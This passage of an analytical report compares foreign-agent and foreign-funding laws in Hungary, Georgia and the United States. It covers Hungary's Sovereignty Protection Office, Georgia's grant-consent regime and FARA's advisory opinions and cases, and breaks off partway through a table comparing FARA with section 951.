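In June 2024 the office opened investigations into Transparency International Hungary, which monitors corruption, and Átlátszó, a nonprofit that publishes investigative journalism. Telex's *European Commission takes Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Act to European Court of Justice* (2024) reports that the office also drew up a list of news outlets it considered "pro-war". Telex, an independent news site, was on the list.

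That October, the office published a report portraying Átlátszó as part of a foreign-funded network that harmed Hungary. Transparency International Hungary challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which rejected its complaint in November, partly because the office could not impose penalties. Both organizations already published their accounts and named their main funders, so the public learned little about their funding that wasn't already available.

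Like any public accusation, such an investigation could take up a group's time, run up legal fees and drive away donors. The accuser here was also a state body that could demand information. The duty to cooperate extended to identifying anonymous sources, so the group's sources had reason to worry. Other journalists could see what happened to Átlátszó and avoid stories or grants that might attract the same attention.

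The groups also could not appeal the office's investigations to any court. Because the office's reports imposed no penalty, the Constitutional Court could treat them as harmless. A group could still sue for defamation over a false statement, but a phrase like "serves foreign interests" is hard to prove false in court.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) says the government created the office to target independent journalists, civil society organizations and academics with foreign funding. The office's first two targets fit that description, since investigating official corruption was a large part of their work.

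### The case against the office

The Commission began formal proceedings against the law in February 2024 and gave the government two months to amend it or explain itself. It took the next step in May, decided in October to go to court, and filed the case on December 4, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 4 December 2024* (2025). Euronews noted that the Commission did not ask the judges to suspend the law in the meantime.

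*The EU Commission has blinked first*, a 2024 opinion article in EUobserver, criticized this choice. It warned that the law would probably stay in force until the 2026 election, which it did, and that the fear created by earlier laws had outlasted the rulings against them.

On February 12, 2026, Juliane Kokott gave her opinion as one of the court's advocates general, independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges decide. Hungary had argued that protecting its sovereignty and national identity was a matter for Hungary alone. Kokott disagreed because the office's investigations could affect companies and groups that worked across borders.

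Kokott accepted much of the government's stated purpose, agreeing that states may guard against disinformation from abroad and against lobbying and political influence on behalf of foreign powers. The Commission would have difficulty disputing this, since it has proposed an EU directive on lobbying for foreign governments. But Kokott found that some of the office's powers went too far for those aims. She thought the threat of an investigation, an accusatory report and possible prosecution could lead journalists to censor themselves and make it harder for associations to work and raise money. She also found that the law did not clearly protect lawyer-client confidentiality or adequately limit the office's use of personal data.

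She treats the investigation and the report as restrictions in themselves, which answers the Constitutional Court's point about penalties. Like the 2020 ruling, her reasoning is based on what the law could do rather than on a count of canceled stories or lost grants.

Such an opinion usually indicates how the court will rule but is not a judgment, according to Telex's *Law establishing Sovereignty Protection Office violates EU law* (2026). *Hungary* (2026), a chronology by the German legal scholar Wahl that runs to mid-August 2026, lists the opinion but no judgment.

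### The 2025 bill

By early 2025 Orbán faced a serious rival in Péter Magyar, a former insider in Orbán's Fidesz party whose new party, Tisza, was rising in the polls. In a speech that March, Orbán compared politicians, judges, journalists and activists paid from abroad to bugs that had survived the winter, and promised to clear them out by Easter. On May 13 János Halász, a Fidesz member of parliament, introduced a bill "on the transparency of public life".

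The bill would have given the office's reports the legal force they lacked. The office could have proposed that the government put an organization on a list of those that endangered Hungary's sovereignty by using foreign money to influence public life. The bill's definition of endangering sovereignty included portraying certain constitutional values in a negative light, among them Hungary's democratic character and the traditional family, so a foreign-funded group might have been listed for reporting that Hungarian elections were unfair.

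A listed organization would have needed the tax authority's consent to accept any amount of money from abroad, including EU grants. If it accepted money without consent, it would have been fined 25 times the amount, so a group that took €2,000 from a foundation in Vienna would have owed €50,000. Authorities could have shut the group down if it did not pay or if it accepted money without consent again.

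The bill would also have restricted domestic funding. Hungarians can assign 1 percent of their income tax to a nonprofit of their choice. This costs them nothing and is a valuable source of income for small groups, but a listed organization would have lost it. Its Hungarian donors would also have had to declare in writing that their gifts did not come from abroad, which might deter someone who wanted to give €10 without creating a record of it. The organization's leaders would have had to publicly declare their own wealth.

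The 2017 act let a group keep its foreign money if it accepted the label. Under the bill, the government would decide which groups to list, and a listed group could lose both its foreign and Hungarian income. A group could challenge its listing in court, but the restrictions would still apply during the case and could bankrupt the group before the court ruled.

Thousands of people protested in Budapest, editors across Europe condemned the bill, and the Commission asked the government to withdraw it. In early June, Máté Kocsis, the leader of the Fidesz group in parliament, postponed the vote until the autumn. He said the party agreed on the aim but was still debating the means.

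That explanation may be partly true. The bill was broad enough to threaten companies that owned news outlets, and some people outside the opposition also had reservations about it. But Fidesz had a two-thirds majority and usually passed what it wanted, so it would not normally have needed months to settle a disagreement about details. The election due in April 2026 is a more likely reason. The bill had given the opposition an issue to rally around, and passing it might have provoked another dispute over EU funds. The Commission was already withholding large payments to Hungary, and by 2025 this gave it real economic and political leverage, according to Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026). No published evidence establishes how much each of these considerations mattered.

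Parliament did not vote on the bill that autumn. The threat still harmed advocacy groups, because a group that might lose its foreign income within months cannot easily hire staff or sign a lease.

### Foreign money in the 2022 campaign

The government's best argument for the 2023 act concerned the April 2022 election, in which six opposition parties backed Péter Márki-Zay for prime minister. That August, after losing, Márki-Zay said publicly that money from the United States had helped pay for the campaign. An American nonprofit, Action for Democracy, had given about 1.8 billion forints (roughly €4.5 million) to his political movement. The nonprofit said the money came from private donors but did not publish their names.

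Hungarian law already banned parties from accepting foreign donations. Márki-Zay's movement was an association, not a party, so the opposition argued that the ban did not apply. The government said this was a way around the ban, and the State Audit Office later penalized opposition parties over campaign support it considered illegal.

The government had grounds for concern because the sum was large for a Hungarian campaign, the recipient was a candidate's own organization, and voters learned of the money only after voting. A country that bans foreign donations to parties has good reason to stop an association linked to a candidate from taking them instead. The 2017 act might have helped if it had still been in force. The movement would have had to register and name Action for Democracy as a donor, although the yearly declaration might not have come before the vote.

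But the episode justifies a rule about election money, and the 2023 act contained one. The Commission did not challenge that rule and, according to the Court of Justice's account of the case, did not dispute that a state may ban, expose and punish foreign funding of parties and candidates. It objected to the office, and the events of 2022 do little to explain why Hungary needed one. Transparency International Hungary and Átlátszó fielded no candidates. An authority worried about another Action for Democracy would have examined campaign accounts, and it could have done so with an auditor's ordinary powers and with its decisions open to appeal.

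The government's concern about fair elections was also selective. OSCE observers reported that the government's publicly funded messages overlapped heavily with the Fidesz campaign in the 2022 election. Orbán won with a two-thirds majority, so the foreign money did not decide the election.

### After the 2026 election

On April 12, 2026, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, and Magyar became prime minister in May. Abolishing the Sovereignty Protection Office had been one of the party's main promises. Because the constitution provided for the office, parliament first amended the constitution on June 15, which Tisza could do with its two-thirds majority. On June 30 parliament voted 135 to 44, with six abstentions, to close the office, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). Fidesz and its allies voted against.

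The new law states that the office performed no real public function. Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026) reports that the law also describes the office's true purpose as putting political pressure on citizens, organizations and the press. This is the judgment of the office's opponents, so it carries less weight than a court's would. The law was officially published that same night (Windisch, *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették*, 2026) and took effect in mid-July. The Justice Ministry received the office's assets but not its duties. The office's president, Tamás Lánczi, lost his post without severance pay and had to declare his assets.

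The 2025 bill had never reached a vote. The office it depended on no longer existed, and Fidesz had lost the majority needed to pass it.

The Court of Justice therefore ended only the first of the three attempts. It took three years to rule, and Hungary took nearly another year to repeal the law. Voters ended the second attempt after the office had operated for more than two years. The court still achieved more than the European Court of Human Rights did against Russia, because Orbán's government repealed the 2017 act and never again required every foreign-funded group to carry a label. The prospect of fines and lost EU funds gave Hungary a reason to comply that Russia did not have.

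EU money had less effect on the office itself. The Commission withheld billions over corruption, the courts and other matters, but Orbán kept the office throughout. In May 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that Hungary could receive about €16.4 billion if it made the necessary reforms, according to Wahl. By then Hungary had a government that wanted to close the office regardless of the money.

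Abolishing the office did not automatically end the Commission's case, because the judges assess a law as it stood when the Commission's last deadline expired. But the Commission may withdraw a case that no longer has a practical purpose. If it does, there will be no binding EU judgment on whether a government may set up an office to investigate its critics and publish accusations against them, provided the office leaves penalties to others.

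## Georgia: a registration law followed by control of grants

In less than two years, Georgia went from requiring foreign-funded groups to carry a label to threatening them with prison for accepting unapproved grants. The Georgian Dream party, which has governed since 2012, made these changes in five main steps:

| Adopted | Law | What it targets | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence | Getting more than 20 percent of income from abroad without registering | Fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,330) a year |
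| April 2025 | Foreign Agents Registration Act | Acting for a foreign principal without registering | Five years in prison |
| April 2025 | Grants law amendments | Accepting a foreign grant without government consent | Fine of twice the grant |
| January 2026 | Criminal code amendment | Laundering money connected to political activity | 12 years in prison |
| March 2026 | Grants law amendments | Accepting foreign funding without government consent | Six years in prison |

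### A bill withdrawn and revived

The party made its first attempt in March 2023, when parliament received two similar bills, one on "transparency of foreign influence" and one on "registration of foreign agents". Parliament dropped both that month after mass protests. In December the European Union made Georgia a candidate for membership. Melashvili (2026), in a paper for the German Marshall Fund, notes that one of the EU's nine conditions was that civil society could operate freely.

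On April 3, 2024, the party announced it was bringing back the first bill. Its leader in parliament said only the label had changed, from "agents of foreign influence" to "organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Parliament passed the bill on May 14, amid more mass protests, and overrode President Salome Zourabichvili's veto two weeks later. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024) found that the drafters had consulted nobody outside the state. Parliament also made late changes to the text and did not publish them immediately.

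The law applies to nonprofit organizations, broadcasters, and owners of newspapers and news sites that get more than 20 percent of their yearly income from a "foreign power". A foreign power can be a government, any organization not set up under Georgian law, or one person without Georgian citizenship. If a village theater got 11,000 lari of its 50,000 lari yearly income from a retired Dutch teacher who likes its plays, the law would treat the theater as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. The law leaves out ordinary businesses, so it would not apply to a mining company owned entirely by a foreign state.

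A group that meets the test must join a public register and declare its finances every year. The Justice Ministry can register a group against its will. It can also investigate a group twice a year to see whether it should have registered, and a written complaint is enough to start an investigation. The late changes let the ministry demand personal data, including people's ethnic origin, political views, religious beliefs and sex lives. Refusing to hand over information brings a fine of 5,000 lari.

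### Why most groups refused to register

Before the law passed, groups told the Venice Commission that many of them would not register, because registering would mean accepting a false description of themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026), based on interviews with 15 activists, lawyers and group leaders, found the same objection two years later. Some groups also worried about the people they served. A disability rights group considered registering but stopped when it saw that the ministry required beneficiaries' medical data, which the group had no legal right to disclose.

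By January 2026, 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active nonprofit organizations had registered. Many of the others presumably had too little foreign income for the law to apply. Of 136 organizations that challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, only three registered, but the challengers were among the law's firmest opponents. Both figures therefore probably make refusal look more common than it was among the groups the law covered.

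As of February 20, 2026, the government had not fined any organization for failing to register, according to an expert the OSCE appointed to investigate Georgia. Instead, it wrote a harsher foreign-agent bill in 2025. According to the official note attached to that bill, the earlier law had failed because most foreign-funded groups would not register.

### A translation of FARA

Parliament adopted the new act on April 1, 2025, and kept the old one in force. Officials called the new act an "exact analogue" of the American FARA. It requires individuals as well as organizations to register if they have certain ties to a foreign principal and engage in political activities in its interests. They must then report on their activities, finances and beneficiaries every six months, and mark their material as the work of a foreign agent.

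In 2024, the Venice Commission used FARA to show what was wrong with Georgia's earlier law. It explained that nobody has to register under FARA simply for receiving foreign money, and that only about 5 percent of registrants are nonprofits. Once Georgia had adopted a version of FARA, officials could answer that their critics were objecting to an American law.

The commission had also made FARA sound narrower than it is. It wrote that an agent must be under a very high degree of foreign control, but the American text also covers people who act at a foreigner's "request". Much of what limits FARA in practice is outside its text, so Georgia could not copy it by translating the statute. American courts have ruled on what makes someone an agent, and the US Justice Department publishes some of its advice on who must register. Georgian officials and judges had no such rulings or advice of their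 own to follow. FARA's exemption for some registered lobbyists also depends on a separate American law, the LDA.

The Georgian act also seems to go further. Human Rights Watch understands it to cover people who act under a foreign principal's "financing", as well as its direction, request or control. Human Rights Watch also says that political activity can include telling foreign partners about the state of democracy or human rights in Georgia. A lawyer with a Swedish grant who emails the funder an account of an unfair trial might therefore have to register.

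In October 2025 the Venice Commission rejected the "exact analogue" argument. Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia’s Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision* quotes the commission as saying that "not only the statutory text" matters, but also the case law and institutions around it. The commission found that the Anti-Corruption Bureau, which first enforced the act, had too much discretion and too few guarantees of independence.

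Georgia's courts have done little to restrain the bureau. In June 2025 eight prominent groups received almost identical court orders to give the bureau large amounts of legal, financial and personal information. Dozens of groups later challenged similar demands under the grants law, and all failed. The Social Justice Center's *The Acute Human Rights Crisis in Georgia* (2025) describes the courts as fully captured by the ruling party. The center is not neutral, since the authorities froze its bank accounts, but the near-identical orders suggest that judges were not examining each case closely. In the United States, by contrast, First Choice persuaded the Supreme Court to let it challenge a demand for its donors' names in federal court.

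In the summer of 2025 the bureau wrote to at least seven organizations, asking why they had not registered as foreign agents and warning of criminal charges. Five told Human Rights Watch that they had replied with detailed legal arguments and heard nothing back. By December the register listed only 12 agents. Human Rights Watch's account, published in July 2026, mentions no convictions under the act, but Grlz Wave, a feminist media platform, paid a lawyer $2,000 to answer one request from the bureau. It also turned down new funding and returned money to several donors so that the act would not apply to it.

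### Consent for every foreign grant

The two registration laws worked poorly when groups refused to register. The grants law had a better chance of working because it stopped the money before it reached the groups.

Since April 2025, foreign donors have needed the Georgian government's consent to make a grant. A group that accepted €20,000 without consent would owe a fine of €40,000, twice the grant. Hungary's abandoned bill had a much heavier fine, but only for groups on a government list, whereas Georgia's rule applies to every group. A decree made consent depend on whether the grant fits "the government's program, key strategic documents, and the state's interests". A group that opposes a government plan is therefore unlikely to get foreign money to campaign against it.

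In June 2025 parliament expanded the definition of a grant to include technical and expert help. The March 2026 amendments added prison terms, treated foreign individuals as donors, and covered consultancy contracts with foreign entities for work that could influence Georgian policy. They apply retroactively, and they bar employees of groups that officials consider to be pursuing foreign interests from joining a political party for eight years. Under the January amendment to the criminal code, a group that tries to get around the grants law could face money-laundering charges, because the authorities can treat unapproved foreign funding as illicit income.

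The government says it approves most applications. It told Human Rights Watch that between April 2025 and June 2026 it had received 222 applications worth about 109 million lari (roughly $41 million):

| Decision | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 177 | More than 60 million lari |
| Rejected | 10 | Not given |
| Under review | 35 | More than 44.2 million lari |

Officials had approved about 80 percent of the applications but only a little over half of the money. The undecided applications averaged about 1.3 million lari each, nearly four times the average for approved ones, perhaps because large grants take longer to check. But for a group with salaries to pay, a delay can do as much harm as a refusal, and it gives the group no decision to challenge.

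The approval rate also leaves out donors who never applied because they expected a refusal. Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, told the OSCE's expert that the government approves grants without "political content". The refused projects that Human Rights Watch knows of include a British embassy project to help four groups monitor the 2025 local elections, and an LGBT rights organization's health care and harm reduction work.

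When the government restricted foreign grants in April 2025, it set up a State Grant Management Agency to fund groups from the state budget instead. In September 2026 Kobakhidze announced that the agency would close by the end of the year. The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026) quotes him describing NGOs as "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign political intervention. Russia, by contrast, increased its own grants as it drove out foreign donors, though most went to groups it favored.

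### Frozen accounts and questioning

Georgian Dream suspended Georgia's bid to join the EU in November 2024, which caused widespread public anger, according to JURIST's *Georgia’s new laws criminalize peaceful protest, rights group warns* (2025). In early 2025, the authorities opened a criminal investigation into alleged sabotage during the protests and also alleged that people had helped hostile foreign actors by spreading false information to bring sanctions on the country.

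As part of this investigation, the authorities froze the accounts of five groups in March 2025. Some of them had been paying protesters' fines, which the government had sharply increased. In August the authorities froze the accounts of seven more groups, including the country's main election monitor, the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED). A member of one group said a judge had justified the freeze by citing the group's purchase of 30 gas masks, protective goggles and several flags. The group said the equipment was for its own staff, who were monitoring or peacefully attending the protests.

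By July 2026 prosecutors had not charged any of these groups or their representatives. One organization had raised enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not spend it. An account freeze can therefore force a group to close before anyone has to prove that it broke the law.

Investigators have also questioned people about what they told foreigners. In December 2025 the State Security Service opened an inquiry into a BBC report that police had used toxic agents on demonstrators, and summoned people who had described the incidents in the report. In April 2026 the service questioned Ucha Nanuashvili, a former public defender, for giving information about human rights in Georgia to the OSCE's expert. It made Nanuashvili sign an agreement not to discuss the questioning.

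### The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association

The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA), which gave free legal aid, has faced most of these laws in turn. It led the challenge to the 2024 law in Strasbourg, and its February 2026 briefing for the OSCE still calls it "the Russian law". A group like GYLA risked a fine of 25,000 lari for each year it did not register. It could have survived that, and the government was not collecting the fines.

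The laws of April 2025 were much more dangerous for GYLA, whose leaders now risked up to five years in prison if officials decided they were foreign agents. If GYLA accepted a grant of 100,000 lari without consent, it would owe 200,000 lari. In September 2025 it joined other organizations in a second case in Strasbourg, against the foreign-agent act.

In March 2026 Georgia raised the maximum penalty for taking an unapproved grant to six years in prison. GYLA then cut its staff heavily, suspended its free legal aid, and kept its remaining money for strategic litigation, a small number of cases that might change the law. It has also closed its Batumi office, which had regularly given legal help to smaller local groups. GYLA was not among the 12 groups with frozen accounts, so control over foreign grants seems to have been enough to end much of its work.

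### The ruling party's case

Georgian Dream defends the law as a transparency measure. In 2024 the speaker of parliament wrote to the Council of Europe that the law was essential for this purpose and met European standards. The law states that registration does not restrict what a group may do. The head of the Anti-Corruption Bureau later complained that wealthy NGOs were "hiding behind good deeds" while doing undeclared political work. Donors and NGOs can have real influence in a country as small as Georgia, and voters may reasonably want to know who pays for groups that monitor elections or draft laws.

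The party also claims that foreign money pays for unrest. Officials told the Venice Commission that foreign actors had influenced several groups to spread disinformation against the state's interests. DFWatch's *Tbilisi accused of crackdown over ‘sabotage’ case* reports that prosecutors said the August 2025 freezes were meant to prevent a "Maidan-style" insurrection, a reference to the protests that toppled Ukraine's president in 2014. *Georgia Tightens Grip on Dissent with Controversial Laws* (Shamanauri, 2026) reports that supporters of the 2026 bills argued the bills protected Georgian sovereignty.

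The transparency argument is weak because Georgia already had many of the rules it needed. Groups that wanted tax relief on foreign-funded projects had to appear in a public online register, nonprofits declared their salaries to the tax office every month, and lobbyists filed public reports. One official database of grants was voluntary, which left gaps, but the government could have closed them by making it compulsory.

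Prosecutors have not brought a case alleging that a group paid for attacks on police. If they could prove one, the argument about unrest would be serious. When a group pays a demonstrator's fine, the money goes to the state, and gas masks protect anyone near a protest, violent or not. Fear of insurrection also does not explain why the government should decide whether an LGBT group may accept money for health care.

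### The Venice Commission, Strasbourg and the EU

The Venice Commission found that the 2024 law failed every test the commission applied. It judged the terms too vague, the demands for personal data unjustified, and transparency alone an insufficient reason to restrict freedom of association. The government had not assessed what threat foreign funding posed, and officials could not explain why a group that got 20 percent of its income from abroad was under foreign influence. The commission also predicted that the label would deter Georgian donors, who might not want their names in a registered group's files.

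In October 2025 the Venice Commission called for the repeal of the foreign-agent act and of a ban on foreign funding for broadcasters. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission publishes Opinion on the Law of Georgia* says the commission found no clear criteria for refusing a grant and no adequate safeguards. But the commission accepted new limits on in-kind support for political parties. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, refused to repeal the laws, and a senior member of parliament from the party said it had "not sought the commission's opinion", according to JAMnews' *We definitely won't repeal the laws*.

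The Strasbourg court has at least three cases to decide, and all of them appear to be still open:

- In the first, GYLA and 135 other organizations are challenging the 2024 law.
- The second concerns the foreign-agent act. In September 2026 Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, told the court that the act was "comparable in intrusiveness" to Russia's laws, according to The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026).
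- The third concerns the frozen accounts of five groups. Georgia Today's *ECHR begins examining case over frozen accounts of five Georgian NGOs* (2026) reports that the court began to examine the merits on June 25, 2026. On December 4, Human Rights Watch announced that it had submitted arguments in support of the claim that Georgia misuses financial controls to cripple independent groups.

Unlike Russia, Georgia still belongs to the Council of Europe and has to obey the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. But the Russian groups waited nine years for a judgment, and few Georgian groups could last that long without foreign money.

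The EU had less power over Georgia than over Hungary, because its main influence was the prospect of membership. In 2024, after parliament passed the foreign influence law and other repressive legislation, the EU declared the accession process "de facto halted". The government did not repeal the law, and that November it suspended its membership bid. EU sanctions on the responsible officials would require every member state to agree, and they had not done so by July 2026.

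According to Sputnik Georgia, a Russian state outlet, Kobakhidze said in September 2026 that the fight against foreign agents had brought results, and he thanked the US Justice Department for a reminder that transparency about foreign influence matters.

### Closures and departures

In the best count of closures, a Georgian research organization found that only 37 of 114 community groups active in 2024 were still operating in 2025. Of the 136 organizations in the first Strasbourg case, 109 reported that they had struggled or failed to raise money, and 97 had lost some or all of their staff. The Social Justice Center interviewed 100 civil society representatives and found that 94 percent of the organizations had reduced their activities.

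The groups reported these figures themselves, and they had reason to emphasize the damage. The United States also canceled most of its foreign aid programs in 2025, which would have hurt many Georgian groups even under the old laws. But the American cuts do not explain the frozen accounts or the money that groups returned to donors.

Some of the damage came from local officials rather than the laws themselves. After the Kakheti Regional Development Foundation, in eastern Georgia, publicly criticized the foreign-agent law, the municipality refused to renew the lease on the foundation's training center. The foundation had to leave in February 2026, which effectively ended programs that had served about 1,000 people a year.

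No reliable figure exists for how many groups or activists have moved abroad. Two researchers who studied Russian influence operations left after police raided their homes in October 2024 and a court froze their accounts. Georgia had been a refuge for activists from other countries, and OMCT's *Under Siege* reports that they now face unjustified refusals of asylum. Moving abroad may not free an organization from the grants law, because since March 2026 the law has also covered groups registered in other countries if their work substantially concerns Georgia.

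## The US Foreign Agents Registration Act and nonprofit groups

The Russian and Georgian governments both defended their foreign-agent laws by pointing to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Congress passed FARA in 1938, when German and Soviet propaganda was circulating in the United States. In *United States v. Peace Information Center* (1951), the federal trial court in Washington quoted the law's original purpose, which was to use registration to let Americans know who was spreading foreign propaganda among them.

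Prosecutors first used the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1939, against three Soviet propagandists. In the Second World War era, the government charged 61 people and organizations and won convictions against 36, according to FARA.us, a website run by specialist lawyers. Congress rewrote the law in 1966 to concentrate on lobbying for foreign interests, and prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases between then and 2016, according to the speech *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. The special counsel's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election then revived enforcement.

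### What makes a group an agent

FARA covers people and organizations that act for a "foreign principal". The term includes foreign governments and political parties, but also foreign companies, nonprofits and private individuals, even if they have no connection to a government. A housing charity in Oslo is a foreign principal, and so is an American citizen who has settled there.

An agent is someone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work for it in the United States. For advocacy groups, the most important kind is "political activities", which means trying to influence American officials or any section of the public on US policy. The law also covers publicity, handling money for the principal and representing it before officials. Advocacy groups routinely do some of this work, so whether one must register usually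 depends on its relationship with the foreign principal.

Foreign money alone does not create that relationship. If the Oslo charity makes an unconditional gift and the American group spends it on a campaign of its own, the group has not acted at anyone's order or request.

Foreign money can still matter indirectly, because the definition also covers people who act at the request of someone whose activities a foreign principal has "financed, or subsidized in whole or in major part". Suppose the Oslo charity provides most of an American coalition's budget, and the coalition asks a tenants' group in Ohio to testify for a bill. If the tenants testify, they are acting at the request of a largely foreign-funded organization, even if they have never heard of the charity. They would be agents only if they also testified "for or in the interests of" the charity, but a cautious lawyer could not rule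 that out.

An agent must register within ten days, report every six months, label the material it distributes for the principal and file copies within 48 hours, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century*. Anyone can read the filings online. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

The Attorney General can also ask a court to order someone to register, but this is rare. A 2019 court order was the first in nearly 30 years. More often, the Justice Department writes a letter telling a group to register. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update* identifies only one recipient, the Al Jazeera affiliate AJ+, that apparently neither registered nor faced a lawsuit.

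### Between a command and a plea

The word "request" causes most of the uncertainty, because people who work on the same cause often ask each other for things. The leading case is *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982). The committee, a New York group known as Noraid, raised money for the families of imprisoned Irish republicans. It had registered as the agent of a relief committee in Belfast, but the government believed it also worked for the Irish Republican Army and sued to make it register as the IRA's agent.

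Noraid argued that, as in ordinary business law, a person is an agent only if the principal can control them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed and ruled for the government. But the judges also thought Congress could not have meant "request" in its weakest sense, which would cover a great deal of innocent conduct, and placed its meaning "somewhere between a command and a plea". A general appeal for support does not make everyone who responds an agent, but a foreigner who asks a particular person or small group to do a particular thing may create an agency relationship, depending on the circumstances.

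The Justice Department tried to make this more precise in a 2020 memo. The department asks whether the principal has some power over the agent, or whether the agent feels some obligation to do what the principal asked. This helps with easy cases. If a foundation in Oslo emails a hundred American groups to say that a housing bill deserves support, a group doesn't become an agent by agreeing. If the foundation asks one group to testify and provides half of that group's budget, the group may well feel obliged to do it. Neither the court nor the memo clearly settles the most common case, in which a group designs a project and the foundation suggests a couple of changes and then pays for it.

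A group that is unsure whether it must register can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for an advisory opinion. Each opinion applies only to the facts in the request, and the department removes the names before publishing it. In 75 of the first 199 published opinions, the department told the person or group to register, according to FARA.us' *Updated FARA Advisory Opinions Index*.

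Some of these opinions interpret agency very broadly. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* summarizes one from October 2021 about an American peace organization with a grant from a foreign government. The organization said the grant had "no strings attached", but the department found that it was an agent because the funding agreement required it to meet stated objectives and submit a final report, as most grant agreements do. A December 2023 opinion concerned a group working on atrocity crimes that had discussed training a foreign government's officials and sharing information with them. Neither side paid the other, and the group would decide for itself what to share. The department still thought the group would have to register, and that the registration would cover its reports to American officials, which the foreign government had not asked for.

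Other groups showed that they were acting on their own initiative. In May 2023 the Justice Department told a nonprofit that it did not have to register to send retired American officers to lecture a foreign country's officials, or to lobby Congress to strengthen that country's security, because no foreigner had asked it to do either.

### Exemptions for companies, scholars and lobbyists

A group that counts as an agent may still be exempt, but it has to prove that an exemption applies. One exemption covers private, nonpolitical trade and commerce. Another covers religious, academic, scientific and artistic work, but not political activities. In January 2022 the Justice Department told a foreign university's vice president for government relations to register, because the job included dealing with the US government. The scientific exemption covers a physicist who shares data with a laboratory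 in Seoul, but it may no longer apply if the laboratory asks the physicist to urge Congress to fund the research.

Some agents can register under the LDA instead, with less paperwork and no label. Bloomberg Law's *Clearing the Mist Surrounding the Foreign Agents Registration Act* explains that this option is generally closed to those who work for a foreign government or political party. It is also of limited use to a group that only runs public campaigns.

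The most important exemption for nonprofits is section 613(d)(2), which covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". In March 2024 the department used it to exempt an American nonprofit that had received a grant from a foreign nonprofit. It relied on three facts:

- The work under the grant directly furthered the American group's own objectives.
- The donor did not significantly influence the group's activities.
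- No foreign government or party directed the activities, and the activities did not directly promote such a body's interests.

This is the nearest thing an American group with a foreign donor has to a checklist. Other opinions show how easily a different set of facts can change the answer:

| Date | Plan or activity | Must register? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A law firm would sue American companies in cases that a foreign nonprofit paid for | Yes | The nonprofit helped find plaintiffs, could stop the money and did not expect to disclose its role |
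| October 2024 | A consultant would campaign for sanctions on a country's fossil fuels on behalf of a foreign nonprofit | Yes | The work served the nonprofit's aims and seemed to promote a foreign government's interests |
| October 2024 | A nonprofit would run a conference abroad with a foreign research institute | Yes | It had agreed to pay for American policymakers to attend an event that advanced the institute's interests |
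| June 2025 | A nonprofit under a foreign company's control recommended policy changes | No | It dealt only with harms in the United States, and no foreign government was involved |

The Justice Department's *Request for an Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2025) concerns an American nonprofit that published reports on online platforms and met officials to discuss them. A foreign company could appoint one of the nonprofit's directors, and that director could remove any of the others. The nonprofit argued that it merely shared a mission with the company. The department answered that the power to control the board was enough to make the nonprofit an agent, even if the company never used that power, but exempted the nonprofit under section 613(d)(2).

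So a group that planned a conference as an equal partner with a foreign institute had to register, but a group whose board a foreigner could replace did not. The department's reasoning can explain the difference, since the first group helped to stage an event abroad and the second worked on American problems. But few people who run a charity would predict it.

The exemption has also narrowed. According to FARA.us' *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions*, the department used to exempt anyone whose work was neither directed by a foreign government or political party nor meant to promote its interests. That fit the purpose of the 1995 amendments, which were intended to have agents of other foreigners register under the LDA instead. By 2024 the department was also considering whether a private foreign group's aims outweighed the American group's.

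### W.E.B. Du Bois and the Peace Information Center

The best-known early prosecution of an advocacy group depended on whether the group was working for a foreigner or only shared the foreigner's aims. In April 1950 W.E.B. Du Bois, the historian and sociologist who had helped found the NAACP, became chairman of the new Peace Information Center in New York. The center campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, mainly by circulating the Stockholm Appeal, a petition from a Soviet-supported international peace movement.

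That August the Justice Department told the center to register. The center refused, saying it was an American organization with American aims, and closed in October. In February 1951 a grand jury indicted it anyway, along with five of its officers, alleging that the center had acted as an agent of the Paris committee that had issued the appeal. Du Bois, who was about to turn 83, faced up to five years in prison.

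The center tried to have the case dismissed on constitutional grounds, but the trial court in Washington upheld FARA and let the case proceed. The trial opened that November. Prosecutors showed that the center and the Paris committee had promoted the same petition at the same time, but not that the committee had asked the center to act or that the center had agreed to represent it. The judge acquitted all the defendants as soon as the prosecution finished, without sending the case to the jury.

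The law worked in that the judge insisted on evidence of agency, but the center had already closed. Du Bois had spent much of the year raising money for the defense, many old allies had kept their distance, and the State Department refused him a passport for most of the 1950s. The government had a legitimate concern, since Moscow did use the peace movement for its own ends, but it prosecuted people for publicly supporting a petition that was openly foreign in origin.

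### Section 951

Section 951 of the federal criminal code also deals with foreign agents, and journalists and activists often confuse it with FARA. Congress wrote it for a different problem. Prosecutors usually apply it to spying, secret information-gathering or the purchase of technology for foreign governments, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The two laws differ in several ways:

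| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign party | Any foreign government, party, company, group or person | A foreign government or official |
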